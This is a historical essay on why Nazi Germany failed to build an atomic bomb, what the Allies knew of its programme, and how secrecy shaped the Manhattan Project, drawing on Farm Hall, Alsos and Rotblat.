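Popp and colleagues say Oak Ridge cost three times as much as the V-2 rocket, but by their own exchange rate it cost one and a half times as much. Copying the whole American programme would have cost Germany more than twice as much as the V-2, while a plutonium programme alone would have cost less than 60 percent as much as the rocket. Germany could therefore have paid for the plutonium route, and it spent more on the V-2, which did little to change the war.

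Germany also faced shortages that exchange rates do not show. By 1941 its steel production met only about half of the armed forces' demand. Germany made less than 14 tonnes of uranium metal during the whole war, while the small American reactor at Oak Ridge alone held 100 tonnes. Germany would also have had to build its plants underground to protect them from bombing. Popp and colleagues note that about 60,000 concentration camp prisoners and forced labourers worked on the V-2, and that a third of them died. They expect that a German plutonium works would also have used prisoners, with little protection from radiation.

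Electricity was less of an obstacle for Germany than it seems. At the end of the war, Oak Ridge used close to 1 percent of the electricity produced in the United States, an amount equal to about 3 percent of German production in 1943.

Popp and colleagues conclude that Germany could not have built a uranium bomb, but that a determined programme begun by about mid-1940 would have had a small chance of producing a few plutonium bombs in 1944. Even that seems generous, because it allows only four years, and the Allies took more than five to get from the Frisch–Peierls memorandum to the Trinity test.

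### Nobody to press the case

Germany would have had to begin a plutonium programme in the summer of 1940, when it had just defeated France in six weeks. It did not seem to need a new weapon, and no German physicist told the government that it did.

The expulsion of Jewish scientists is part of the reason. Frisch and Peierls had learned their physics from many of the same teachers as the men in the German project, and they had worked out the basis of a bomb in a few days. Germany still had physicists able to do that calculation, but it had lost the people most frightened of what Hitler might do with the answer. Szilard, Wigner, Frisch and Peierls pressed Allied governments to act because they feared a German bomb. The physicists who stayed in Germany knew little about their rivals. *What did the Nazis know about the Manhattan Project* (2013) reprints a conversation from two days before Hiroshima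 in which Walther Gerlach, the German project's last administrator, says they had learned "absolutely nothing" of enemy work on uranium.

Germany was drafting the few specialists it had. Paul Müller, who wrote the German project's 1940 paper on uranium as an explosive, went into the army that year or the next and was dead by the spring of 1942. Such losses would have mattered more in a large programme, such as the one at Los Alamos, which employed about 2,500 people at its peak.

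Divided leadership also wasted material. Diebner favoured uranium cubes and Heisenberg favoured plates, and their groups competed for the same small stocks until Heisenberg adopted cubes. A single director might have got a reactor running, but he probably would not have built a bomb, because neither group was asking for plants to produce plutonium.

The neglect of cyclotrons had more serious consequences. Before there were reactors, only a cyclotron could make a measurable sample of plutonium, and Seaborg's group had used one in 1941 to show that the element would split. The United States had nine cyclotrons in 1939. Germany had only a very small accelerator in Bonn, and Bothe's machine in Heidelberg did not run until shortly before the end of the war. Occupied Copenhagen and Paris also had cyclotrons, but Heisenberg blocked a plan to bring the Danish one to Germany, and his colleague Wolfgang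 Gentner kept the project's scientists away from the French one. Without a sample, German scientists could not give officials the kind of result that Lawrence gave Conant in September 1941.

### What Heisenberg understood

After the war the British held ten German scientists at Farm Hall, a country house in England, and recorded their conversations with hidden microphones. On 6 August 1945 the scientists heard that the Americans had dropped an atomic bomb. At first Heisenberg did not believe it. He doubted that the Americans could have tons of pure uranium-235, and Otto Hahn objected that Heisenberg had once told him a bomb needed very little, as Walker recounts in *Hitler's Atomic Bomb* (2024).

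Heisenberg explained his figure to Hahn with a rough calculation. A chain of 80 doublings would split about half a kilogram of uranium. If a neutron travels some 6 centimetres between fissions in a random direction, then after 80 steps it will typically be about 54 centimetres (√80 × 6) from where it began. A sphere of that radius weighs more than 12 tonnes. The reasoning is wrong because the uranium does not have to contain the whole path of a chain, and only has to be large enough that, on average, more than one neutron from each fission causes another fission. The true figure for a bare sphere is 46 kilograms.

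Paul Lawrence Rose, in a book of 1998, argued that Heisenberg had believed in tons throughout the war, and that this error was why Germany did not try. Meyer and Schwarz (2015), in *The Theory of Nuclear Explosives That Heisenberg Did not Present*, a Max Planck Institute preprint, checked the claim against his report of 1939. The report considers a ball of uranium of radius R inside a reflecting layer, with a neutron source. For every neutron the source supplies, the number that escape is

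1 / cos(R/l)

where l is the diffusion length, a measure of how far neutrons spread in the material. As R approaches (π/2) × l, the cosine falls to zero and the number of neutrons grows without limit. That is the critical radius. According to Meyer and Schwarz, Rose mistook the neutrons from the source for those that the reaction produces, and so read an error into a correct formula. They also note that Heisenberg wrote in 1939 that only almost pure uranium-235 could explode.

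This shows that Heisenberg had the mathematics to find the critical mass, but not that he used it. Meyer and Schwarz themselves say that the report contains no theory of a bomb. Their suggestion that he said "tons" to simplify for Hahn, a chemist, is less convincing, because he had also given the figure as a reason to doubt the news. He most likely never did the calculation properly until he had to. On 14 August, eight days after Hiroshima, he gave his colleagues a lecture in which the critical radius was 6.2 centimetres, which corresponds to a mass of about 19 kilograms. He could presumably have done this calculation in 1940.

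It is unclear whether Heisenberg knew during the war that a bomb needs fast neutrons. At Farm Hall he claimed he had always known. Ord thinks the German programme never considered a fast-neutron bomb, and Müller's 1940 paper assumed slow neutrons and water. The German Army's guess of 10 to 100 kilograms for the critical mass suggests someone understood the problem better, but no surviving paper shows who made the guess or how.

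### Whether the scientists held back

At Farm Hall, von Weizsäcker offered his colleagues another explanation, that they had failed because "all the physicists didn't want to do it, on principle". Hahn said at once that he did not believe it. Erich Bagge, one of the younger men, told Diebner it was absurd for von Weizsäcker to speak for all of them. Heisenberg said only that he had been glad, at the bottom of his heart, to be working on a reactor and not a bomb. The journalist Thomas Powers went much further in 1993, arguing that Heisenberg had deliberately killed the project.

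Heisenberg's behaviour in 1942 is hard to reconcile with Powers's view. If he had wanted officials to forget about the bomb, he would not have told them about an explosive of unimaginable effect. His obstruction over the Danish cyclotron fits Powers's view better, although he may simply have been protecting Bohr's laboratory.

Walker (1990), in *Heisenberg, Goudsmit and the German Atomic Bomb*, called the German work a nuclear weapons programme whose scientists knew what they were doing. In his later book he says that whether Germany tried to build a bomb depends on what "trying" means, since the state never attempted the industrial effort but the scientists worked as hard as their resources allowed. Popp and colleagues dispute that the scientists worked that hard. They cite the lack of work on plutonium and bomb physics, and the roughly 500 papers on nuclear physics and cosmic rays that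 German journals published during the war, many by the project's own members. Popp and colleagues have the better evidence on this point, because scientists working as hard as they could towards a bomb would have tried to calculate how one worked. But the same evidence fits scientists who were reluctant, were more interested in other physics, or were doing the job the Army had given them, which was to build a reactor.

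Heisenberg's purpose in visiting Bohr in occupied Copenhagen in September 1941 is also uncertain. He and von Weizsäcker later claimed they had hoped, through Bohr, to persuade physicists on both sides not to build atomic bombs. Walker thinks Heisenberg wanted to learn how far the Americans had got, because he feared they might drop an atomic bomb on Germany. Nobody recorded the conversation at the time, and the two men never agreed on what Heisenberg had said.

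## What the Allies knew about Germany, and why the work went on

Allied leaders learned almost none of this until late in the war. In June 1942, the same month Speer agreed to pay for research but not for factories, Arthur Compton warned Bush that Germany might drop atomic bombs on the United States in 1943. It was November 1944 before American investigators, searching the University of Strasbourg, saw documents showing that Germany had no bomb. By then the Americans had built most of their plants. They finished the bomb and used it on Japan, which American intelligence had never treated as an atomic threat.

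### The evidence up to 1942

Houghton (2013), in *The Principal Uncertainty*, a dissertation on American atomic intelligence, argues that the fear of a German bomb looks irrational in hindsight but was reasonable in the summer of 1942. Chemists in Berlin had discovered fission, and Germany had stopped selling Czechoslovak uranium. American scientists returning from Europe in the summer of 1939 described a large group in Berlin working on isotope separation. That June, the physicist Siegfried Flügge asked in a German journal whether nuclear energy could be exploited on a technical scale, and in August he published a popular version in a newspaper. Peter Debye, the Dutch director of the Kaiser Wilhelm Institute for Physics, reached the United States in January 1940 and said the Germans had forced him out. He had noticed that almost everyone in Germany who knew about atomic physics or isotope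 separation was visiting his institute.

Germany had also conquered much of what a bomb programme needed, including the Czechoslovak uranium mines, the Norwegian heavy-water plant, and cyclotrons in Paris and Copenhagen. The Americans assumed it had captured hundreds or even thousands of tons of Congolese ore in Belgium. In December 1941 Harold Urey passed on news from British sources that the Germans were making a special paraffin from Norwegian heavy hydrogen. Compton could think of no use for the paraffin except as a reactor moderator.

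Many of the American physicists had studied in Germany and knew their rivals personally. Heisenberg toured the United States in the summer of 1939 and turned down several job offers. He spent a week in Michigan with his old friend Samuel Goudsmit, a Dutch-born physicist who later led the search for Heisenberg's laboratory. Most of his hosts concluded that he was a nationalist who would do whatever his country needed in the coming war. Otto Hahn had helped to develop poison gas in the First World War, so the Americans expected him to work on weapons again.

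American scientists guessed that Germany was between six months and three years ahead. On 22 June 1942 Compton wrote to Bush that the threat was "even more imminent than we supposed". He warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943", a year before the first American bombs were expected. On his blog Restricted Data, the historian Alex Wellerstein notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about Germany, and that the warning suited him because he wanted the American work to go faster. Compton did have a third-hand rumour, which was nine months old and false. Three weeks earlier Szilard had told him that a German physicist's son, arriving from Switzerland, had said the Germans had a chain reaction going.

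Apart from the rumour, most of this evidence was accurate. It showed that Germany could start a bomb programme, but not that it had, so the Americans assumed that the Germans would make the same decision they had just made themselves. This was a fair guess until the spring of 1942, because scientists in both countries knew roughly the same physics.

### The alarm over radioactive poisons

Allied intelligence had only small fragments of information, and Preston (2017) argues that uncertainty and fear of the worst case drove the Allies to act. The alarm over radioactive poisons is one example. A running reactor builds up intensely radioactive waste. Smyth wrote in 1945 that he and Wigner had calculated, early in the programme, that one day's waste from a 100,000-kilowatt reactor might make a large area uninhabitable. To scatter such waste, an enemy needed only a reactor, not separated uranium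 or a bomb design, so this weapon could arrive years before a bomb.

In 1943, with Fermi's reactor already working in Chicago, Groves had Conant, Compton and Urey study the danger. Their concern came mainly from physics. If the Germans were ahead, they presumably had a reactor too, and might have been collecting its waste for months.

In January 1944 Groves wrote to Field Marshal John Dill, Britain's senior military representative in Washington, about the chance that Germany would use an atomic weapon. The letter is in a Manhattan Project folder labelled "Radiological Defense", so Groves was probably thinking of radioactive poisons as well as bombs. He agreed with the British that an attack was unlikely, but their evidence was "indirect and negative", and he could not "accept it as a final conclusion". He first wanted somebody to explain away the repeated reports that Germany had enough raw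 material and its scientists' early interest in the subject. Nobody could have done so, because both were true, and by that standard Groves could not have ruled out a German weapon until Allied troops had occupied the laboratories.

Before the Normandy landings in June 1944, the Army quietly sent radiation detectors to England and asked medical officers to report any unexplained fogging of film. The troops met no radioactive weapons. Germany never had a working reactor, so it had no radioactive waste to scatter. The precautions still made sense because detectors cost little compared with the harm an unexpected attack could have done, but that reasoning is harder to apply to the Manhattan Project, which cost nearly $2 billion.

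The Americans did not always treat missing information as dangerous. According to Houghton, they made no great effort to find out what Japan was doing. They assumed it lacked the uranium, the industry and enough good physicists, and they had seen no sign that it was interested. Japan did have a project, which grew to about 100 researchers by Ord's account, although it never came close to a bomb. After the war, American experts thought the Soviet Union could not have a bomb before 1953, but it tested one in 1949. In each case, the Americans had little direct evidence and relied on their general opinion of the country's science. They rated Germany's science highest.

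### What British and American intelligence concluded

Ord finds it surprising that the Allies spied so little on the German project, since they had started their own out of fear of it. The trouble they took to destroy the heavy-water plant in Norway makes this even stranger. Until mid-1943 the American effort consisted mostly of scientists asking their European contacts for news, and Houghton says they collected nothing anyone could act on. That summer the government put Groves in charge of all atomic intelligence. Late that year he set up an intelligence group, which worked more closely with the British.

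Britain had much better sources in Germany and the neutral countries. One was Paul Rosbaud, an Austrian chemist who worked for the scientific publisher Springer and spied for the British. By the end of 1943 British intelligence had concluded that the German project was making no real progress. Heisenberg's movements were too easy to follow for a man running a secret weapons programme, and the British could find no factories of the size such a programme would need. They passed their conclusion on to the Manhattan Project, and Groves's letter to Dill was part of his response.

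Military History Now's *The Bomb That Wasn't Needed* (2018) claims that the British could have told Washington much earlier. By the summer of 1942, it says, they knew that Norwegian heavy water was going to several separate laboratories, at least one of them purely academic, which suggested that the German work was still exploratory. The article also says that the Americans had not yet launched their own programme, but Roosevelt had approved production that January. The clue was weaker than it sounds, because the American work was also spread across university laboratories that summer. A German agent who had followed graphite deliveries to Columbia and Chicago could have wrongly concluded that the Americans were only doing research.

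Allied confidence grew gradually, as the table shows.

| Date | Who | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| June 1942 | Compton | German bombs possible in 1943 |
| End of 1943 | British intelligence | The German project is not going anywhere |
| January 1944 | Groves | A German atomic weapon is unlikely, but the evidence is not conclusive |
| February 1944 | Stimson, to members of Congress | "We are probably in a race with the enemy" |
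| June 1944 | Stimson, to some of the same members | The United States "had been" in a serious race in the early part of the work |
| June 1944 | Bush, at the same briefing | The Americans are "probably now well ahead" |
| Late November 1944 | Goudsmit | Germany has no bomb and is unlikely to get one in a reasonable time |
| Spring 1945 | Groves and Goudsmit | Confirmed by captured scientists, laboratories and materials |

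Wellerstein points out that Stimson changed tense between February and June 1944, and argues that by June officials were using the German threat to justify what they had already done. Stimson was asking Congress to keep paying for a secret project, so his words are imperfect evidence of what he privately believed. But a German threat would have been the easiest argument for more money, so he had little reason to play it down unless he thought it was fading.

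### The Alsos mission

Groves commanded the Alsos mission, whose code name is Greek for "grove". He was furious when he learned the name's origin, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Alsos Mission* (2014).

Goudsmit became its chief scientist. When a committee interviewed him in the autumn of 1943, it told him only that he would follow the troops and collect evidence on German science. Afterwards, HistoryNet recounts, a major took him aside and told him that his real task was to look into the atomic bomb. He was useful partly because he had no part in the American project and could tell the Germans little about it if they captured him.

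The mission started in Italy, where it questioned two scientists. They guessed that a German bomb would take at least ten years, but they had done no atomic work for the Germans and had no inside knowledge. By the summer of 1944 the mission had seven operations officers and 33 scientists, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. Its first members entered Rennes on 9 August. Later that month its military commander, Colonel Boris Pash, drove into Paris with the leading troops.

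The Concord Review's *A German Bomb* (2023) describes how evidence from Paris and from the Philips factory at Eindhoven, in the Netherlands, pointed to the University of Strasbourg. The Germans had annexed the city, and Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker was a professor at the university. When the Allies took Strasbourg in November 1944, Alsos agents searched laboratories, offices and homes, arrested scientists, and pulled unburned scraps of paper from a stove chimney. Von Weizsäcker had left for Germany, but his calculations and letters were still in Strasbourg.

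The prisoners told Goudsmit nothing useful, so he read the papers by candlelight while shells were still falling on the city. The papers described a small research project that had not even built a working reactor. German scientists had worked on several ways of separating uranium-235, so Big Think oversimplifies when it says the Germans failed because they did not realise how to refine it. The papers also confirmed a British report that Heisenberg had moved his laboratory to Hechingen, about seventy miles from Strasbourg.

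Years later, Goudsmit called the papers "irrefutable documentary evidence" in a statement reprinted in the U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944*. He was less sure at the time. One professor's papers could not show what was happening in every German laboratory, so his team kept looking and tested river water for radioactivity that a reactor might have released. Late in 1944 the Americans also sent an armed agent, Moe Berg, to hear Heisenberg lecture in Zurich. Berg did not think Heisenberg was working on a bomb, but Wellerstein doubts that Groves would have relied on one man's impression.

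Historians differ slightly about when Groves accepted the result. His biographer, Stan Norris, puts it at the end of November or the beginning of December 1944, in a comment on Wellerstein's *The “Doubts” of General Groves (1946)* (2012). In his later article, Wellerstein thinks Groves was not entirely convinced until the following spring. Groves may well have believed Goudsmit in December while still wanting the laboratories, scientists and uranium in American hands. The remaining doubt was also useful to him because it gave the scientists a reason to keep working. According to Norris, Groves tried to limit how many of them heard the news, though Goudsmit probably told some when he got back.

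### Joseph Rotblat leaves Los Alamos

Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist, had worked on fission with James Chadwick in Liverpool and came to Los Alamos with the British team early in 1944. In the National Security Archive's *Interview with Professor Joseph Rotblat*, he says he thought of the bomb in February 1939 and tried to put it out of his mind. When Germany overran Poland, he decided that Britain needed a bomb so that the threat of retaliation would deter Hitler from using one. Frisch and Peierls reached the same conclusion a few months later.

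As soon as Rotblat saw the size of the American effort, he doubted that Germany could match it, but he stayed because the Germans might have found a shortcut. In March 1944, by his account, Groves remarked over dinner at the Chadwicks' that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets, who were then doing much of the fighting against Germany. Rotblat also talked to Niels Bohr, who worried about an arms race between East and West. Late in 1944 Chadwick told Rotblat of an intelligence report that the Germans were not working on a bomb. "The whole purpose of my being in Los Alamos ceased to be", Rotblat recalled in *Rotblat Account*, and he asked to leave.

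Security officers responded with a thick file accusing Rotblat of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. He showed that much of it was invented, but the officers still forbade him to tell his colleagues why he was leaving. According to The New York Review of Books, they threatened to arrest him if he did. He and Chadwick agreed to say that he was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve.

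Rotblat's biographer Andrew Brown argues that the project partly pushed him out. Rotblat had refused to become British or American, and Groves did not want people taking what they knew to other countries after the war. A dispute with the British over French scientists in the project made this more awkward for Chadwick, who had reason to remove anyone on his team who was not British. But Wellerstein dates that dispute to December 1944, and OSTI's *Joseph Rotblat* dates Rotblat's request to leave to November. If both dates are right, the dispute did not prompt the request, though it may have made Chadwick more willing to let him go. At the start of *Leaving the bomb project*, Rotblat (1985) said that he had left out personal matters, and that this did not make them unimportant.

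The dinner with Groves probably had less influence than the news about Germany, since Rotblat stayed for another eight months after it.

### Why the others stayed

Sources usually describe Rotblat as the only scientist to leave Los Alamos for reasons of conscience. Pablo, commenting in an online discussion of this history, says the others had the same information. Anyone at Los Alamos could see the scale of the American effort, and the others also knew that Germany was nearing defeat. They were less likely to know about the intelligence report, which Groves tried to keep from spreading.

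Rotblat says the most common reason his colleagues stayed was "pure and simple scientific curiosity". They wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb could wait until after the test. Some believed the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and in his interview he adds that reports of Japanese cruelty to prisoners changed many people's minds. Others thought the work should stop but feared for their careers. Most, he says, had no moral qualms and were content to let other people decide. He could not discuss the question openly while he was leaving, so he drew on conversations from before he resigned and others much later. His account is plausible, but he disagreed with the colleagues he describes about whether to stay.

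The project's leaders, rather than its scientists, controlled it, and they had been considering Japan as a possible target since 1943. In May 1943 Groves's supervising committee discussed dropping the first bomb on the Japanese fleet at Truk, in the Pacific. It preferred a Japanese target partly because, if the bomb failed to explode, Japan would learn less from it than Germany would. In June Bush told Roosevelt that "our emphasis on the program would shift" if they had Japan in mind instead of Germany. In September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, Roosevelt and Churchill agreed that they might, after "mature consideration", use the bomb against Japan.

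None of this shows that they had ruled out Germany as a target. Wellerstein thinks Roosevelt might have used a bomb there if one had been ready early in 1945. Either way, the aim was shifting from deterring a German bomb to attacking a country without one. Rotblat and Szilard had joined for deterrence, so Szilard's later opposition was less of a change of heart than it looks.

Once the leaders expected to use the bomb in the Pacific, Germany's failure gave them no reason to stop. They expected Japan to keep fighting, and an invasion would kill a great many people. Ord considers this the main reason for using the bomb.

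The money already spent also mattered. James Byrnes, soon to be Secretary of State, told Szilard in 1945 that Congress would want to know what it had got for $2 billion. Ord calls this a terrible reason for dropping a bomb, and past spending did not justify killing people. But the plants were mostly built by the end of 1944, so finishing the bomb cost much less than starting one. An official who would never have approved the project in 1942 for use against Japan alone could reasonably have finished it in 1945.

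American leaders also hoped that the bomb would help them against Moscow. According to Ord, they hoped to end the war before Soviet troops could earn a share in the control of Japan, and to impress Stalin in the negotiations over Europe. If Rotblat's dinner story is accurate, Groves had the idea by March 1944. Rotblat published the story more than forty years later, and Wellerstein finds Groves's remark plausible but a little "too perfect". The Alsos mission gives firmer evidence of the change in priorities. Soon after the fighting ended, its members entered a German town the night before Soviet forces were due to occupy it and took a large stock of radium without telling the Soviets.

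Oppenheimer testified at a government hearing in 1954 that Los Alamos never worked harder to speed things up than between Germany's surrender and the use of the bomb. The laboratory had a design and growing supplies of plutonium, so extra effort could bring the test forward by days or weeks. It also had a diplomatic deadline, because Truman was due to meet Stalin at Potsdam in July. And with Germany beaten, the bomb could affect the war only if the laboratory finished it before Japan surrendered.

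### Would better intelligence have stopped the project?

Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher on catastrophic risks, accepts in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* that the scientists were "surely right" to push for the bomb in 1942, given how little they knew. But Germany decided that June not to build one, so the Americans were racing against nobody. Belfield argues that better intelligence in 1942 could have reduced the need for the project, freed resources for other war production, and delayed nuclear weapons. Soviet scientists would also have taken longer, because they could not have copied American work. He also asks whether the scientists would have worked so hard if they had known that no other country had a serious programme.

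The obvious reply is that Germany could have restarted its bomb program. Even a spy in Speer's office could have reported only what Speer thought in June 1942. The Allies could not count on noticing a restart then, because they still expected a bomb to need far less industry than it did. By 1944 they had built the plants themselves and knew how hard it would be to hide one in a country under constant bombing. The risk of a German restart was therefore a strong reason to continue in 1942 and a weak one by 1944. But stopping also became harder over the same period, which weakens Belfield's case. The Americans had spent very little by September 1942, when they knew least about Germany.

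The work continued even after good intelligence arrived, which is further evidence that such intelligence would not have stopped it. The British shared their conclusion around the end of 1943, and 1944 became the project's most expensive year. The Strasbourg papers did not slow it either. The leaders had wanted the bomb for more than deterrence from an early stage, and the MAUD report had argued in 1941 that it would be worth having even after the war.

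Better intelligence about Germany in 1942 would more likely have slowed the project than ended it. Roosevelt would probably have kept the research going, but Groves might have found it harder to get top priority for copper, steel and machinists. He might also have recruited fewer physicists. Only one scientist left Los Alamos in 1944 on learning that Germany had abandoned its bomb project, but declining a job is easier than leaving one, and many of those recruited in 1943 could have worked on radar instead. The first bombs were ready only days before Japan surrendered. With a six-month delay, the war might have ended without them, or the Americans might have used them in 1946 during an invasion of Japan.

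## Secrecy and what it did to the pace

German scientists knew even less about the American work than the Allies knew about theirs, partly because American physicists stopped publishing on fission in the summer of 1940, eighteen months before the United States entered the war. This probably delayed Germany only slightly, and it did not keep the main facts from the Soviet Union. Secrecy had larger effects inside the US programme, where it slowed some of the research and limited decisions about the bomb to very few people.

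### The attempt to stop publication in 1939

Szilard first proposed a secrecy pact in 1935, when he suggested to Frederick Lindemann, the head of physics at Oxford, that physicists share dangerous results only with colleagues in Britain, America and one or two other countries. According to the historian Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976), the British were unenthusiastic because they thought Szilard's chain reaction would not work (the versions he had in mind would not have), suspected that he wanted to make money from his patent, and disliked secrecy in science.

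When news of fission reached New York in January 1939, Szilard asked Fermi to keep the work quiet. Fermi answered "Nuts!" On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris, warning that neutrons from fission might make bombs possible. He did not ask the French to hold anything back, and described the letter as a precaution, to explain a cable he might send in a few weeks. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie that he was working on fission, but did not mention secrecy. No cable came, so the French assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea, and in mid-March they published their finding that fission releases neutrons.

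Fermi and Szilard had found the same thing at Columbia. They sent their papers to the *Physical Review* on 16 March, the day after German troops marched into what was left of Czechoslovakia. Three days later Szilard and Teller pressed Fermi to delay publication. Fermi thought publishing was basic to scientific morality, but he said that this was a democracy and he would accept the majority's view, so he asked the journal to wait.

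The French paper then arrived, and Fermi thought there was no secret left to keep. Szilard disagreed, because nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, which determines whether a chain reaction is possible. He also expected Joliot-Curie to give in eventually, since the Americans could read French results without revealing their own. They left the decision to George Pegram, the head of physics.

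While Pegram considered it, Szilard's friends gathered support. On 31 March Victor Weisskopf, an Austrian émigré, cabled a proposal to Joliot-Curie's colleague Hans Halban. Physicists would still send their papers to journals, to establish who had made a discovery first, but the journals would delay printing them. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two leading British physicists agreed to help, as did Bohr, who doubted that the plan would work, and a group at the Carnegie Institution in Washington that had also seen neutrons from uranium.

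The French replied that the proposal was very reasonable but came too late, because an American news service had already reported the Washington group's work. That group had seen a different and harmless effect. The official Smyth Report (Atomic Archive copy) instead gives a letter in the *Physical Review* as the reason. The Washington group also published in that journal, so both explanations may refer to the same research.

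Weart found several other motives. Joliot-Curie believed in the international fellowship of scientists. His team needed to publish first to win money for nuclear power, and could hardly believe that everyone would keep a pact proposed by two refugees. They also thought a bomb was many years away because, as far as anyone knew, one would take tons of natural uranium. Later in April Joliot-Curie told Szilard that he accepted the principle, but a pact would have to cover every laboratory likely to take up the subject. Szilard's pact deliberately left out Germany and the Soviet Union, so Joliot-Curie's condition would have made it pointless.

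On 22 April the French published an estimate of three to four neutrons per fission. This was too encouraging, since the true figure is about 2.5. The Columbia group's estimate of about two made a chain reaction look barely possible. The French paper prompted George Thomson to warn the British government. In Germany it prompted Georg Joos to write to the education ministry and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth to write to the War Office, and German officials held their secret meeting on fission a week after the paper appeared.

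Katja Grace examined Szilard's efforts in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of AI. She concluded that the French publication caused several powers to start nuclear programmes, according to MIRI's summary, *New report* (2015). The evidence for this is good for Germany and Britain but weaker for the Soviet Union, where Georgy Flerov and L. I. Rusinov made the measurement themselves, according to the *History of the Soviet Atomic Industry*. Other laboratories could repeat the experiment, so a successful pact would probably have delayed the rival programmes by months, not years.

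### The papers that physicists withheld

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans continued. Szilard suggested to Lyman Briggs that young physicists who gave up publishing should get extra pay, since they had reputations to make. The Uranium Committee did nothing until April 1940, when an admiral at one of its meetings suggested that the physicists censor themselves.

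In February, Szilard had already asked the *Physical Review* to hold his own paper on a graphite reactor. *Memorandum* (1940), a note of 12 March that mentions the paper, estimated that the reactor would need about 10 tons of uranium and perhaps 50 tons of graphite. Fermi's first reactor needed eight times as much graphite, so the design would have looked much cheaper to a rival than it was. Szilard also persuaded Herbert Anderson, a graduate student, to hold back a doctoral thesis that was already in proof.

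That spring Szilard asked Fermi to withhold the new measurement showing that carbon absorbs few neutrons. Fermi lost his temper, but Pegram eventually took Szilard's side. In late May Louis Turner sent Szilard his paper predicting plutonium. Szilard persuaded him to delay it by falsely implying that an official secrecy scheme was under way.

On 15 June the *Physical Review* published a letter from Edwin McMillan and Philip Abelson at Berkeley announcing neptunium, the first step towards plutonium. They had not seen the connection with fission, but others had, and protests came from as far away as Britain. Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, was already writing to journal editors to propose that they send doubtful papers to a committee of the National Research Council, whose members would decide by post whether to print them. Authors would get credit later, with the original date. Within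 weeks Breit's group controlled nearly everything American physicists published on fission. Weart says the government took no part, although the Smyth Report lists Briggs, a federal official, among the committee's members.

The table gives the probable effect of each paper on other countries. Most of the dates for their discoveries come from Ord.

| Result | Fate | Effect on other countries | Strength of the evidence |
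|---|---|---|---|
| Neutrons per fission, April 1939 | Published | Started official work in Germany and Britain | Strong, because scientists wrote to their governments soon after it appeared |
| Szilard's reactor paper, February 1940 | Withheld | May have cost the Soviets up to three years on reactor layout, which they corrected in 1943 with the help of spies | Moderate, because they might have overlooked the paper |
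| Fermi's carbon measurement, spring 1940 | Withheld | Little in Germany, some in Britain | Disputed |
| Turner's paper on plutonium, May 1940 | Withheld | A few weeks at most in Germany, which had the idea by July, but possibly years in the Soviet Union, which learned of it from spies in 1943 | Good for Germany, weaker for the Soviet Union |
| Discovery of neptunium, June 1940 | Published | None at first, though the Soviets used it in 1943 | Fairly good |

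Park and colleagues have shown that German graphite really was too impure for a reactor. This weakens Weart's earlier suggestion that Germany had wrongly rejected graphite, and that publishing the carbon measurement might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord adds that Soviet physicists published a correct assessment of graphite in the *Physical Review* in 1940, and that the countries that needed it seem not to have noticed. Secrecy over carbon more clearly affected an ally, Britain, whose scientists had measured graphite wrongly and regarded it as a poor choice until the Americans corrected them. The mistake did little harm, since Britain had put its effort into uranium-235.

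Grace concluded that Szilard's secrecy probably slowed Germany "in expectation", meaning on average across the ways events might have gone. She added that it may not have mattered much, because the German project fell far behind for other reasons. Szilard could not have known that in 1940, and withholding a paper did very little harm to the US programme.

### What the silence revealed

The censorship itself gave the Soviets a clue that the West was working on a bomb. In 1940, Flerov and Konstantin Petrzhak had discovered that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron, and they published the result in the *Physical Review*. In 1942, as a Red Army lieutenant, Flerov came across recent foreign journals. According to Scientific Russia's *В 1913 году родился русский физик Георгий Флёров*, he saw that articles on nuclear subjects had disappeared, concluded that the West was working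 on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. Ord dates the Soviet inference to 1940, but the Nuclear Museum also places Flerov's letters to Stalin and to the physicist Igor Kurchatov in 1942.

Flerov's reasoning was correct but probably not decisive. Stalin started a small weapons programme in late 1942 or early 1943, and the Wilson Center attributes his decision to both his scientists and his intelligence reports. His spies had supplied a summary of the British MAUD report more than a year earlier. *Reflections on “Making the Atomic Bomb”* (Windows on Theory, 2023), a computer scientist's notes on Richard Rhodes's history, claims that German physicists also noticed the missing names and deduced that the Americans had a major project. That claim is hard to reconcile with Walther Gerlach's remark at Farm Hall that the Germans had learned nothing of enemy work on uranium.

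### Compartmentalisation

Once the Army took over, the project also kept secrets from its own staff. Under compartmentalisation, people learned only what their task required. Thousands of operators at Oak Ridge adjusted dials without knowing that they were separating uranium, and scientists needed permission to discuss their work with colleagues at another site.

Groves defended the rule in his 1962 memoir, *Now It Can Be Told*, as the heart of his security system. A spy or a careless talker could give away only one part of the project. He also thought it made people more efficient, because scientists who did not know about other problems would concentrate on their own. He was concerned about Russia as well as Germany. In 1954 he testified that within about two weeks of taking charge he had come to regard Russia as the enemy, and had run the project on that basis.

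At Los Alamos, Oppenheimer resisted compartmentalization, arguing that physicists, chemists and engineers could not design a bomb unless they understood one another's difficulties. He held a weekly colloquium where the scientific staff heard about the whole project. Groves disliked it but let it continue. In return, the staff accepted isolation, censored mail and restrictions on travel. Edward Condon, Oppenheimer's deputy, resigned in the spring of 1943 after about six weeks, giving the security policy as a main reason.

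In his lecture *Los Alamos from Below*, Richard Feynman gave an example of how much secrecy could slow people down. The Army had assigned technically trained young soldiers to run calculations on punched-card machines without telling them what the numbers were for. They finished three problems in nine months. After Oppenheimer got permission for Feynman to explain the work, they finished nine problems in three months. Feynman was recalling this decades later, and his group had also improved its methods, but some of the improvements came from the soldiers, who began inventing better procedures once they knew the purpose.

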